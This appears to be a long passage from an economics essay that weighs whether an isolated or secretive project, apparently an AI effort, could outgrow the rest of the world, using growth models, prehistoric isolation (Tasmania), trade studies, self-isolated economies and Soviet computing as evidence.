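Researchers have estimated c by comparing research effort with the progress it produced. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) examined industries, products and firms, and found that research effort was rising while progress per researcher fell sharply. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, which now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

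Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, converts these figures into values of c. For chips, c is the total growth in researchers divided by the total growth in chip density, both in logarithms. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, which is about 2.9 in logarithms. Density grew at a steady 35 percent a year for four decades, which is about 14, so c is about 0.2. For the whole American economy, he gets about 3.

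Both values assume that b is 1. If researchers duplicate a lot of work, b is lower, but the same data then give a proportionally lower c, so the ratio b/c remains about a third for the whole economy. The 22 percent depends only on that ratio.

An isolated unit would fall much further behind in chips, where c is 0.2. If it had a tenth of the world's chip researchers, its chips would be about 5 percent as dense as everyone else's after ten years, and eventually only 0.001 percent as dense. Ideas run out much more slowly in chip design than in the economy as a whole, so the rest of the world would keep pulling ahead for much longer before its progress slowed. A project that depends on one fast-moving technology could therefore lose far more than the figure for the whole economy suggests.

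Economists also disagree about the long run. Jones concedes in *Growth and Ideas* that the stability of American growth could not by itself rule out a c as low as 0.05, which would make his model behave much like Romer's for centuries. Other economists have proposed models in which a larger economy spreads its researchers over more products, so having more researchers doesn't by itself raise growth, but devoting a larger share of the workforce to research does. In those models, an isolated economy would grow more slowly permanently if it did less research for its size.

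### What the equation implies for a leader

In Jones's model, an isolated group can outgrow the world only if its number of researchers grows faster than everyone else's. If b/c is a third, technology grows a third as fast as the number of researchers, so for the group's technology to grow 7 percentage points faster per year, its number of researchers must grow 21 points faster. No country could sustain that for long with human researchers, though it might with AI systems.

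Having most of the world's researchers does not by itself produce a runaway lead either. Suppose a bloc with 60 percent of the world's researchers separates from the rest. In the long run, the bloc has 84 percent of the technology it would have had in an open world, and the others have 74 percent, so the bloc's technological lead levels off at about 14 percent. Davidson's scenario requires the larger economy to turn its extra output into extra workers or researchers, so that S grows faster in the bloc than elsewhere.

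A secretive project also gains less from secrecy when ideas get harder to find. The earlier calculation in effect set c at zero, which let a secretive project that matched everyone else's research extend its lead without limit. With c at 3, such a project's research slows as it gets ahead, and its lead levels off at about 47 percent. A project that does a tenth as much research as everyone else ends up 8.5 percent ahead instead of 11 percent.

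### Populations that the rising sea cut off

The end of the last ice age provided a natural experiment for testing these models. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the sea and flooded the land bridges between continents, which separated societies roughly at random. Nobody could run a similar experiment on modern economies, because it would mean isolating them for several centuries. The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, used this separation to test whether larger populations made faster progress.

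Kremer's model resembles Romer's, with the whole population in place of the researchers. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, so a larger population produces more inventions. Better technology then feeds more people. If several regions start with similar technology and population density, the largest region should advance fastest and become the most densely populated.

In 1500, just after Columbus had reconnected the Old World and the Americas, the regions ranked in technology as Kremer's model predicts. The Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with farming, cities and the calendars of the Aztecs and Maya. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians did so with fewer kinds of tools. On Flinders Island, a much smaller island near Tasmania, the population had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut it off.

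| Region | Land area, million km² | Population around 1500 | People per km² | Kremer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

If technology were unrelated to size, the four inhabited regions would fall into this order by chance one time in 24, or one time in 120 with Flinders Island included. The population densities fit less well. Kremer's model predicts less than a sixth of the actual density in the Americas, and Tasmania may have been more densely populated than Australia. Kremer points out that more than half of Australia is inhospitable desert. He also calls the assumptions behind his numerical predictions heroic, since they include equally good land everywhere.

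The main difficulty with the comparison is that the Old World had more plants and animals worth domesticating, as well as more people, and five regions are too few to separate the two explanations. Kremer adds that Britain fell behind the rest of Europe after the sea cut it off around 5500 BC, and that immigrants later brought farming and metalworking. This is a closer comparison because Britain's climate and wildlife were much like those across the Channel, but it is only one case.

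### The dispute over Tasmania

Diamond (1993) notes in *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* that Tasmania also had landscapes and food similar to those of southeastern Australia, 150 miles to the north. When Europeans arrived, Tasmania had about 5,000 people in roughly nine tribes, while Australia had at least 300,000 people in hundreds of tribes. Mainlanders used boomerangs, spear-throwers, fishing nets and stone axes with handles, all of which Tasmanians lacked.

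Some of these tools may have appeared in Australia only after the separation, in which case Tasmanians couldn't have learned about them. But Tasmanians also gave up things their ancestors had. They made bone tools, including needles, 7,000 years ago but had stopped by about 3,500 years ago. They also stopped eating fish, which had supplied around a tenth of their calories. Diamond thinks other societies make similar mistakes but can recover by copying their neighbors. Some Pacific islanders, for example, killed all their pigs because of a taboo and later bought more from other islands.

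The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a way in which a small population could lose skills without anyone choosing to give them up. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), he assumed that everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most do worse than their model, but a few do better by luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of those. With N learners, the average level of skill changes in each generation by

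−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where α is how much a typical learner falls short and β is how much learners vary. A larger group has a better chance of producing someone who surpasses the old master. If α is five times β, about 80 learners are enough to preserve a skill. If a harder skill makes α nine times β, the group needs about 4,500. So a small isolated group could keep its simple skills while losing its most difficult ones.

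Many archaeologists reject the idea that Tasmanian culture declined. They reacted angrily when their colleague Rhys Jones wrote in the 1970s of a "slow strangulation of the mind", which they considered wrong and politically dangerous. Some argue that giving up fish made sense once Tasmanians could hunt seals and seabirds, which provide more fat in a cold climate. Diamond replies that Tasmanians went on eating shellfish, which are also low in fat. He agrees that there was no general decline, because around 4,000 years ago Tasmanians apparently invented a kind of canoe-raft, reached new islands and settled more of Tasmania itself. The anthropologist Dwight Read, answering Henrich in 2006, argued that hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on how risky their food supply is than on the size of their population.

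To limit the effect of geography, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared peoples who lived in similar places. In *Population Size Predicts Technological Complexity in Oceania* (2010), they counted the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten Pacific island societies before industrial technology reached them. Larger populations tended to have more kinds of tools, and tools with more parts. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. There were exceptions, such as Yap, which had fewer people than the Trobriand Islands but 43 kinds of tools to their 19.

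Ten islands is a small sample, and larger islands may offer more kinds of fishing, but the comparison is still better evidence of a link between population and technology than Tasmania alone. It is weaker evidence about modern research, because these societies had no writing to preserve a technique after the last person who knew it died. Good records would probably keep a closed project from losing knowledge, except for tacit knowledge, which people can lose when they stop practicing.

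### Why small countries are not poor

Even if more people produce better technology, a country with more people isn't necessarily richer, because smaller countries can use ideas from abroad. This is the usual explanation for why Denmark is richer than India. Kremer makes the same point with Belgium and Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Belgium has fewer people but can use inventions from at least as many people, and its schools and institutions help it do so. Jones likewise warns against applying his equation to single countries, since nobody thinks Luxembourg or Singapore grows only through the work of its own researchers.

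This answer is incomplete, because even countries that share all their ideas would differ in market size. Standard trade models therefore still predict that small countries will be much poorer than large ones. Natalia Ramondo, Andrés Rodríguez-Clare and Milagro Saborío-Rodríguez offered an explanation in *Trade, Domestic Frictions, and Scale Effects* (2016). Most models treat a country as a single point, as if a factory in Maine could supply customers in California at no extra cost. When the three economists divided countries into regions with trade costs between them, large countries lost much of their predicted advantage. Adding these internal costs raised the model's prediction for Danish income per person from 40 to 81 percent of the American level, much closer to the actual 94 percent.

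Denmark's wealth is therefore weak evidence of how it would fare alone, since the explanation for that wealth depends on access to foreign goods and ideas. Because of the internal costs, a large bloc also gains less from its size than one would expect from its number of people or researchers.

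## Whether closed economies have grown more slowly

Countries that have opened or closed to trade offer more direct evidence than Denmark does, but governments don't do either at random. Economists have spent three decades trying to separate the effect of trade from the other changes that tend to come with it. Most of the better studies find that openness raises income and speeds up growth for some years. Few of them cover anything close to autarky, so the remaining evidence has to come from the few countries that isolated themselves.

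### Trade policy and growth

Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner (1995), in *Economic Reform and the Process of Global Integration*, classed a country as closed if it had any one of five features: an average tariff of at least 40 percent, other barriers covering at least 40 percent of trade, a black-market exchange rate at least 20 percent below the official one, a state monopoly on major exports, or a socialist economic system. They classed the rest as open. *Does Trade Reform Promote Economic Growth?* (Irwin 2019) reports their finding that open economies grew 2.4 percentage points a year faster between 1970 and 1989, after controlling for starting income, schooling, investment and government spending. Over twenty years, that gap would make an open economy about 60 percent richer than a closed one that started at the same income.

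Francisco Rodríguez and Dani Rodrik tested the components of this index separately in *Trade Policy and Economic Growth* (2000). They found that tariffs and other import barriers, the most direct measures of trade policy, had little connection with growth. Nearly all of the index's link with growth came from the black-market exchange rate and state export monopolies. Sachs and Warner had taken their data on export monopolies from a study of African countries, so that component mostly identified countries in sub-Saharan Africa, which grew slowly for many reasons. A large black-market premium usually appears when a government is running out of foreign currency or printing too much of its own, and either can hurt growth regardless of tariffs.

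Wacziarg and Welch (2003) updated Sachs and Warner's index in *Trade Liberalization and Growth* and found that it no longer predicted which countries grew faster in the 1990s. Such an index can mislead. For example, Sachs and Warner counted China as closed, although its exports were growing rapidly.

Comparing each country with its own past avoids some of these problems, because a country's climate and location stay the same when its trade policy changes. In the 2008 version of their paper, Wacziarg and Welch found that between 1950 and 1998, countries grew about 1.5 percentage points a year faster after opening to trade than before. Investment also rose by 1.5 to 2 percent of GDP. These are averages, and the results differed greatly between countries.

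Before-and-after comparisons can mislead because governments rarely cut tariffs alone. They often open up after a crisis, when growth would have recovered anyway, and bring inflation down or sell state companies at the same time. In *Assessing Economic Liberalization Episodes*, Andreas Billmeier and Tommaso Nannicini (2013) tried to allow for this by comparing each country that opened with a weighted average of countries that stayed closed, choosing the weights so that the two had similar histories before the reform. They found that opening raised income in most regions but had no significant effect in the later reforms of the 1990s, mainly in Africa.

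Irwin reviewed this research twenty years after Rodríguez and Rodrik's critique and updated his review in 2025. He concludes that large cuts in import tariffs have raised growth on average, although the effect varies a lot. The evidence is stronger for individual industries, where cheaper imported parts and materials make the companies that use them more productive. So the critique of the 1990s studies was largely correct, but better methods have since confirmed a weaker version of those studies' result.

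None of this shows that closed economies grow more slowly forever. Irwin expects trade reform to raise growth only while an economy moves to a higher level of income. If growth rises by 1.5 percentage points for ten years, the country ends up 16 percent richer than it would have been, and if the increase lasts fifty years, more than twice as rich. A few decades of data make it hard to tell a temporary increase from a lasting one. Most of the countries in these studies were also far behind the leading economies and could grow by adopting existing technology from elsewhere. A leading economy that closed its borders would have less of this kind of growth to lose.

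### Using geography to isolate the effect of trade

Rich countries trade more than poor ones, but this could be because wealth leads to trade. To rule this out, Frankel and Romer (1999), in *Does Trade Cause Growth?*, used geography to predict how much each country would trade. Belgium, for example, is close to several large economies, while New Zealand is far from all of them. Getting richer doesn't change a country's location, so any link between predicted trade and income can't come from wealth leading to trade. They estimated that an increase in trade of one percent of GDP raises income per person by about 2 percent, though with a wide margin of error.

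But geography can also affect income in other ways. Rodríguez and Rodrik pointed out that remote countries tend to be closer to the equator, where tropical diseases are more common and colonial rulers often left behind worse institutions. When they allowed for distance from the equator, the effect of trade was no longer statistically significant. Douglas Irwin and Marko Terviö's *Does Trade Raise Income?* also found the original pattern before the First World War, between the wars and after 1945. But repeating the comparison in other periods doesn't answer the objection, because a country's distance from the equator is the same in every period.

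In *Trade and Income*, Feyrer (2009) used the way cheaper air freight had changed the effective distance between countries. By 2004, air freight cost a tenth of what it had in 1955, which helped some pairs of countries much more than others. A ship from Japan to Germany travels almost 12,000 nautical miles and a plane less than 5,000, whereas the sea and air routes from Germany to the American east coast are about equally long. Feyrer used these differences to predict how each country's trade would grow. He could then compare countries with their own pasts, which removes the influence of climate and of any institutions that hadn't changed.

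Feyrer estimated that a country whose trade rises by 10 percent becomes about 5 percent richer. The growth in trade that he predicted from geography accounted for about 17 percent of the differences in countries' income growth between 1960 and 1995. Because planes carry engineers and investors as well as goods, he acknowledges that his estimate may include the benefits of foreign investment and technology transfer. It might therefore better describe the effect of cutting off goods, people, investment and technology together than of cutting off trade in goods alone.

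Egypt closed the Suez Canal on June 5, 1967, at the start of the Six-Day War, and it stayed closed for exactly eight years. Ships between Asia and Europe had to take much longer routes, while air travel and telephone calls went on as before, so Feyrer (2009) could study the effect of trade in goods more or less on its own. In *Distance, Trade, and Income*, he compared countries whose sea routes had lengthened by different amounts, leaving out oil exporters, the countries at war and their neighbors. Trade took about three years to adjust, and a country whose trade fell by 10 percent lost about 2.5 percent of its income.

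That is half the effect he found for air transport. Feyrer infers that about half of the benefit of globalization comes from trade in goods and the rest from other kinds of contact, such as investment and technology that travels with people. Little other statistical evidence separates the flow of goods from the flow of ideas, and it suggests that a project would lose much less by giving up one of them than by giving up both. The inference is fairly loose because the Suez closure lasted eight years while the growth of air freight took decades, so part of the difference may reflect how much time trade had to affect income. The result also depends somewhat on which countries he leaves out. Adding Jordan would strengthen the effect on income, while adding Sudan would weaken it.

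Both estimates imply much larger losses than the trade formula does. If a country's trade halved, its income would fall by 16 percent according to the Suez estimate and by 29 percent according to the air transport estimate. Under the formula, halving American imports would lower income by 0.8 percent. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Feyrer's figures are averages over many countries, most of which depend on trade far more than the United States does. He also measured the effects of moderate changes in trade, so his percentages can't be extended to a country that stops trading altogether, since they would imply that it loses its entire income.

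More trade doesn't always help an economy. Irwin cites work by Luigi Pascali on the period from 1870 to 1913, when steamships were shortening voyages between countries. Pascali found that only countries with inclusive institutions, which limit rulers' power and protect ordinary people's property, gained from the extra trade.

### Four economies that isolated themselves

The countries that came closest to autarky are too few for statistical analysis, and most kept poor records. None closed its economy completely. The table compares four of them with economies that stayed more open, except for China, which had its own restrictions.

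| Economy | What it closed | What stayed open | Growth in income per person | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1639 to the 1850s | Most trade, and nearly all travel abroad | Dutch and Chinese merchants at Nagasaki, and some trade with Korea and the Ryukyu Islands | Almost none until 1721, then about 0.25% a year | Britain grew about 0.5% a year, while China declined |
| Albania, 1978 to 1990 | Foreign loans, investment and most travel | Trade with Yugoslavia, Italy and others | About zero | Communist eastern Europe also grew very little |
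| Burma, 1962 to 1988 | Private foreign trade, foreign investment and most visitors | Trade by the state, some aid, and smuggling | About 1% a year | Thailand grew nearly 5% a year |
| North Korea, since the 1950s | Most trade outside the communist world, travel and foreign media | Trade with the Soviet Union, and later mainly China and Russia | Unreliable figures, but far below the South's | South Korea is now about 28 times as rich per person |

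Japan's Tokugawa shoguns expelled the Portuguese in 1639 because they saw Christianity as a threat. *Japan and the Great Divergence* (Jean-Pascal Bassino, Stephen Broadberry and colleagues, 2019) estimates Japanese incomes from records of harvests, population and towns. Income per person barely changed between 1600 and 1721, then rose slowly until the country opened. Japan grew more slowly than Britain over the same period but did better than China, where income per person was falling.

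Japan also replaced some of what it had stopped importing. It had bought large amounts of raw silk from China in the seventeenth century, but by the nineteenth it produced so much of its own that silk became its main export as soon as the ports opened. Foreign ideas kept arriving too. In 1720 the government relaxed its ban on foreign books that didn't discuss Christianity, and scholars learned Dutch to study Western medicine and astronomy. The few Dutch ships that came each year brought in an anatomy textbook, which Japanese doctors translated in 1774, but there were too few of them to bring in a cotton mill. After 1870, when Japan was importing machines and hiring foreign engineers, income per person grew by about 1.5 percent a year. Trade can't explain all of this growth, because the new government also abolished the feudal domains and built railways and schools.

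Albania depended on one communist ally after another. It broke with Yugoslavia in 1948 and the Soviet Union in 1961, and China cut off its aid in 1978. By then a new constitution had banned the government from borrowing abroad. *Albanian Economic Performance* (Sandström and Sjöberg 1991) describes the decade after Chinese aid ended as one of stagnation. Output grew slowly, while the population rose by about 2 percent a year. Albania went on exporting chromium and electricity, so it mainly lost the loans, machines and advisers its allies had provided. The timing suggests that losing this support did harm, but communist countries that traded much more freely with one another also stagnated in the 1980s.

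Burma's army seized power in 1962. General Ne Win's government took over foreign trade, banks and most shops, expelled foreign foundations and for a time let visitors stay only 24 hours. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Burma's income per person was about half of Thailand's around 1960 and about a sixth by 1990. The comparison is reasonable because the two countries are neighbors and both exported rice. But much of the damage came from the government paying its own farmers so little for rice that they stopped growing a surplus. Rice exports fell from well over a million tons a year to a few hundred thousand within about a decade.

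### North Korea and the closure of 2020

North Korea is the most isolated economy in the world, and nobody knows its size with much confidence. According to the Korea Economic Institute's *What to Make of North Korea’s Fastest Economic Growth Since 2016*, the government has not published regular national accounts since the 1960s. The usual estimates come from the Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, which relies partly on intelligence reports. Some experts consider these estimates too optimistic.

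When the Allies divided Korea in 1945, the North had most of the heavy industry and electricity, and it was probably at least as rich as the South into the 1960s. By 2025 its income per person was about 3.6 percent of the South's, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026). If the two had the same income per person in 1960, the South's must have grown an average of about 5 percentage points a year faster over the next 65 years.

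For much of that time the North relied on cheap oil and machinery from the Soviet Union. These supplies ended when the Soviet Union collapsed, and the Bank of Korea estimates that output fell every year from 1990 to 1998, by almost a third in total. A famine killed hundreds of thousands of people or more. Economists from the bank and Seoul National University later estimated that in 2018 the country had only 24 percent more buildings and equipment than in 1989, Asia Business Daily reported. This stock was worth 3.9 years of output, compared with about three years in advanced economies, so North Korea produced unusually little with the buildings and equipment it had.

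In January 2020 North Korea closed its borders to keep out Covid-19, halting even most trade with China. Recorded trade fell from about $3.2 billion in 2019 to $0.7 billion in 2021. The closure was as sudden as any in modern times, yet the Bank of Korea estimates that output fell by only 4.5 percent in 2020 and 0.1 percent in 2021. Output fell by another 0.2 percent in 2022, according to The Kathmandu Post's *North Korea posts fastest growth in 8 years in 2024* (2025).

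Feyrer's Suez estimate would have predicted a loss of nearly a third. The trade formula comes closer. Imports fell from roughly a tenth of national income to about 2 percent, which implies a loss of 2 to 8 percent under the formula, depending on how hard the imports were to replace. North Korea had so little trade left in 2019 that losing most of it reduced its income much less than the same percentage fall would in an ordinary country. It had also had decades to learn to do without foreign goods. The Bank of Korea's figure may also be low because it missed some of the damage, since the foreign diplomats and aid workers who might have reported it had left.

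North Korea's output grew by 3.1 percent in 2023, 3.7 percent in 2024 and 3.5 percent in 2025 as the country reopened its borders and supplied weapons and soldiers for Russia's war in Ukraine. Asia Business Daily's *North Korean Economy Sees 3% Growth for Third Consecutive Year* (2026) puts recorded imports in 2025 at $2.66 billion and exports at $0.47 billion. Arms sales and the wages of North Koreans working abroad presumably paid for much of the difference. Even so, output in 2025 was only just above its level in 2017, when the United Nations tightened its sanctions. The recovery supports the view that outside trade helps a closed economy grow, although selling weapons to a country at war is an unusual kind of trade.

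### Closed borders and controlled markets

Governments that close their borders usually also restrict markets and punish dissent, which would slow growth even with open borders. North Korea and Albania abolished private farming and imprisoned people for criticizing the government. North Korea also spends a very large share of its income on its army. South Korea had open trade, private companies and American aid, so no one can say how much of the 28-fold gap between the two Koreas comes from trade alone. A failing economy could also lead rulers to close the border, by making them afraid of what their people might learn from abroad.

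Central planning nearly halted growth in eastern Europe even though countries there traded a good deal with one another, so Albania might have stagnated even if China had kept sending aid. Tokugawa Japan, by contrast, left most farming and commerce in private hands, and its income rose slowly for more than a century behind a nearly closed border. Isolation therefore doesn't have to make an economy shrink, but none of these countries kept up for long with economies that were adopting new technology from all over the world.

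The cases probably understate the cost of full autarky, because each country kept some channel open for the goods or knowledge it needed most. They also can't show how a leader in technology would fare, because none of the four countries was at the frontier when it closed, and none had a domestic source of rapid progress that isolation might have left intact. Hanson can fairly cite them as evidence that isolated regions grow more slowly. But Yudkowsky's self-improving AI would be a different kind of economy, so he could accept the evidence from Burma without changing his view.

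### Industries that grew behind barriers

Some industries have grown faster because a barrier kept foreign competitors out. In 1806 Napoleon banned British goods from the European continent. Smugglers kept bringing them in, but the northern routes became so dangerous that many goods went through southern Europe instead. The cost of shipping British yarn therefore rose much more for northern France than for the south. Réka Juhász used this difference in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2018) to test whether protection helped French cotton spinners, who were struggling to compete with Britain's machines.

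Juhász found that the French regions most protected by the blockade built up mechanized spinning faster than the others and were still ahead decades after the war. They also had higher industrial output per person until the second half of the nineteenth century. This is strong evidence for the old argument that a young industry may need time to learn before it can compete. Because Juhász compared French regions with one another, her results don't show that France as a whole gained from the blockade, which also made many goods more expensive and ruined much of the trade of France's Atlantic ports.

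The blockade cut off one kind of import, but French spinners still had access to foreign technology. They used machines that British inventors had developed, sometimes with the help of British mechanics, and their raw cotton came from abroad. A project at the technological frontier could not benefit in the same way, because its engineers would have no more advanced foreign design to copy.

South Korea protected and subsidized industries too, and its growth is the main reason many economists doubt that free trade is always best. From 1973 to 1979, the government directed cheap loans to steel, shipbuilding, chemicals, machinery and electronics. *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Nathan Lane, 2025) found that these industries grew faster than others, became more competitive abroad, and kept their gains after the program ended. Industries that bought their products also benefited.

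South Korea restricted some imports, but its government expected favored companies to export, which forced them to meet foreign standards and gave them a market far larger than South Korea. They could import the equipment they needed, often free of tariffs. The steelworks at Pohang, which opened in 1973, used Japanese money and technology. When Hyundai designed its first car, it hired a British manager and an Italian designer, and it bought the engines from Mitsubishi. This policy of exporting goods and bringing in as many ideas as possible is almost the reverse of what a secretive AI project would want to do.

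The Soviet Union in the 1930s is the closest example of a large economy growing fast on its own. By Maddison's estimates, its income per person rose by nearly 4 percent a year between 1928 and 1940, while American income per person, after the Great Depression, was barely higher in 1940 than in 1929. Official Soviet figures were much higher, but Western economists don't believe them, and independent estimates also vary a lot depending on the prices used to value the many new machines.

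Soviet growth began with imports. Around 1930 the government bought huge amounts of foreign machinery, paying for it partly with grain, which it kept exporting during a famine that killed millions. The Detroit architect Albert Kahn designed the Stalingrad tractor factory, which workers assembled from steel parts made in the United States. A Cleveland engineering company planned the Magnitogorsk steelworks, and Ford helped build a car factory at Nizhny Novgorod. Thousands of foreign engineers and skilled workers came to install the equipment and train people to use it.

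After 1932 the government cut imports sharply, and by 1937 they had fallen to about 1 percent of national income or less. Most of the foreigners left. Yet the middle of the decade was one of the fastest periods of growth. A large country with plenty of raw materials can evidently grow quickly for several years with hardly any imports, provided it first buys the technology it needs.

Much of that growth came from moving millions of peasants into factories and holding down consumption to pay for more factories, which a country cannot keep doing indefinitely. The factories mostly copied foreign designs. In 1940 Soviet income per person was still less than a third of the American level, so the country still had plenty of existing technology to adopt.

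## Soviet computing and microelectronics

Copying foreign designs worked better for steel and tractors than for computers. By the time Soviet engineers had copied a computer, Western companies were selling a much better one. The Soviet Union educated its people well and eventually had the largest research establishment in the world, but from the mid-1960s its main computers stayed six to eight years behind American ones.

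### The first Soviet machines

Soviet engineers started almost level with the West. Sergei Lebedev's team began building a computer called the MESM in 1948 and had it running in 1951. *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman 1979) calls it the first electronic computer in continental Europe that could store its own programs. Britain had built such a machine two years earlier, and the United States one year earlier. By 1953 Lebedev's larger BESM was also working. It was less powerful than the first American supercomputer but was finished sooner. Few Western machines reached the Soviet Union, but its designers still got Western ideas, mainly from published papers.

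The last great independent design was the BESM-6 of the later 1960s. According to *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), only the most powerful Western computers outperformed it. Goodman, however, compares its processor to that of the CDC 3600, an American machine much slower than the CDC 6600 of 1963–64, and adds that poor memory and unreliable storage devices slowed the BESM-6 further. Soviet factories had built just over 150 BESM-6s by 1977.

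The difference in quantity was greater than the difference in speed. The Soviet Union made perhaps 3,000 of its M-20 and M-220 computers over about fifteen years, while IBM made more than 14,000 of its 1400 series between 1960 and 1963. The Soviet government wanted computers mainly for scientific calculations. American manufacturers, many of which already sold cash registers and typewriters, found that ordinary businesses would buy computers to keep records. These customers needed more memory, better printers and simpler programming, and much of the industry's progress came from meeting these needs.

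The lag grew during these years. The M-220, the transistor version of the M-20, appeared about six years after the first large commercial transistor computer in the United States. Medium-sized Soviet computers first successfully used integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip, about seven years after the circuits first appeared in the United States.

### The decision to copy IBM

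In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs, so a growing organization could buy a larger model without rewriting its software. The Soviet Union tried to build its own family, the Ural-10 series, but the machines were hard to program and poorly suited to keeping records. Goodman doubts that Soviet factories made more than 1,000. IBM had made over 35,000 System/360 machines by 1970.

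Soviet planners decided to copy System/360 for a new series, the Unified System, also known as Ryad. The date of the decision is unclear. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, writes that a senior official had leaked the decision about ten years earlier, but the official history dates it to December 1969, when the Soviet Union and its eastern European allies signed an agreement to build the series together.

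The main argument for copying was software, because IBM and its customers had spent billions of dollars and tens of thousands of years of work on programs that would run on a compatible machine. The System/360 design had also succeeded in the market, which appealed to planners after the failure of the Ural. The East Germans were already copying it, and in 1966 Lebedev's own institute described it favorably in a planning report, according to the online Computer Museum.

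But national pride was a reason to prefer an eastern European design. Poland wanted to continue with computers based on a British model, Czechoslovakia had its own program, and Romania preferred to work with France. By the 1980s some Soviet officials also feared that copying would leave the country permanently behind and weaken its own research, according to *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* (1987), a CIA report on a conference of outside experts.

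### Why the copies stayed behind

A country that starts copying a computer when it goes on sale, and takes as long to copy it as the inventor took to design it, will always be one full development period behind. It can catch up only by copying faster than the leader invents. Goodman found that the Soviet Union and its allies took as long to build Ryad, their copy of IBM's System/360, as IBM had taken to build the original. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) reports that users received both the first Ryad generation and the second, which was modeled on IBM's System/370, seven to eight years after the originals.

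If performance doubles every two years, a machine seven years behind has about an eleventh of the leader's performance. That fraction stays the same as long as the lag does, so copying let Soviet computers improve about as fast as American ones without catching up. Keller's model of delayed ideas predicts the same steady lag.

The Ryad project fits poorly with Davidson's view that copying is easier than inventing because the copier starts with clues. Its engineers had many clues, since IBM's manuals were available worldwide and some eastern European countries had legally bought System/360 computers. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) concluded that documents had helped more than the machines. But the documents described how the computer should behave, and the engineers still had to work out how to build it from Soviet parts.

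The Soviet bloc's IBM-compatible computers used different and often worse parts than IBM's. The fast circuits in one large model overheated, which delayed it by years. Hungarian users tried to run an IBM program on a small Soviet model and failed, although an East German model ran IBM's operating system unchanged. Software was easy to copy, but many customers couldn't use it because they had received little more than half the memory the planners had promised.

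Even a complete foreign factory did not solve the problem. In December 1976 a Japanese company handed over a plant in Yerevan that made a type of computer memory from metal-coated wire. The company itself stopped making this kind of memory the same year. The plant could produce 120 million bits a year, but it made fewer than 8 million in its first eighteen months, less than 5 percent of capacity. The CIA's sources blamed the poor quality of Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment.

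### Zelenograd and the export controls

In August 1962 the Soviet leadership approved a center for microelectronics in Zelenograd, a new town near Moscow. The center put research institutes next to experimental factories, which made chips, materials and production equipment. Malashevich and Malashevich report in *The Zelenograd Center of Microelectronics* that it employed 12,800 people by early 1971, and that in 1976 it became the head of a group of 39 enterprises in several cities with almost 80,000 workers.

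Some of the early knowledge came from people who had lived in the United States. Filipp Staros and Joseph Berg were the assumed names of the American engineers Alfred Sarant and Joel Barr, who ran a design bureau in Leningrad and helped persuade the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to approve the center. Physics Today (1985) describes them as competent but not outstanding, and veterans of Zelenograd dispute how much they contributed. A Soviet engineer, Boris Malin, brought back a Texas Instruments chip from a year of study in Pennsylvania, and the head of the Soviet electronics industry, Alexander Shokin, ordered his staff to copy it exactly. CPU Shack's *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025) quotes this story from Chris Miller's book *Chip War*.

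Through a committee called CoCom, the United States and its allies controlled exports of chips, computers, measuring instruments, precision machines and special materials to communist countries, which restricted what the center could buy. (China's chipmakers now face similar controls.) Time reported that in the 1970s the American government blocked the sale of a $13 million Cyber 76 computer, which the Soviet Union had sought for three years and said was for weather forecasting.

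Soviet agents got around some of these controls. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) estimates that Moscow obtained thousands of pieces of Western equipment each year, legally and illegally. Another CIA assessment, *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Projected Soviet Technological Needs*, calls Western equipment "very important, if not crucial" to Soviet chip production. Malashevich and Malashevich, writing from inside the industry, play this down, saying that the samples arrived in tiny quantities and that exact copies were impossible because Soviet materials and machines were different.

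Soviet engineers already lacked access to much foreign technology, and domestic secrecy kept them from a good deal of Soviet technology too. Officials restricted information so tightly, especially on anything with military uses, that institutes often repeated one another's work without knowing it. Programmers in different institutes, for example, repeatedly wrote the same routines.

### How large the lag was

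In 1985 the CIA estimated Soviet lags by comparing when customers in each country first received similar civilian products.

| Technology | Soviet lag behind the United States |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3 to 5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 years |
| Minicomputers | 4 to 6 years |
| Large software systems | 5 to 10 years |
| Mainframes | 7 to 8 years |
| Supercomputers | at least 9 years |
| High-performance disk drives | about 10 years |
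| Tape drives | 18 years |

These dates understate the Soviet lag because they don't reflect how many machines followed the first delivery or how well they worked. The CIA thought the lag in mainframes would be about four years longer if quantity, quality and value for money were counted. Companies outside the communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was a hundred to a thousand times smaller. One forecast said a factory in Kiev would make 1,500 of the main Soviet minicomputer in 1981. By the end of that year, customers around the world had installed almost 100,000 of the American series it imitated.

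Malashevich and Malashevich give a much more favorable account, claiming that between 1964 and 1980 Zelenograd's designs were never more than three years behind the world's best. By their dates, Intel brought out a memory chip with 4,000 bits in 1974 and Zelenograd's Angstrem factory did so in 1975, and both reached 64,000 bits in 1979. The CIA, by contrast, thought that Soviet factories were probably making only samples of the 64,000-bit chip in the early 1980s. The accounts may differ partly because a design center can produce a good sample years before a factory can make the chip reliably. One of the Malasheviches also works for Angstrem. But both they and the CIA agree that the Soviet Union made far too few chips and fell steadily further behind from about 1980.

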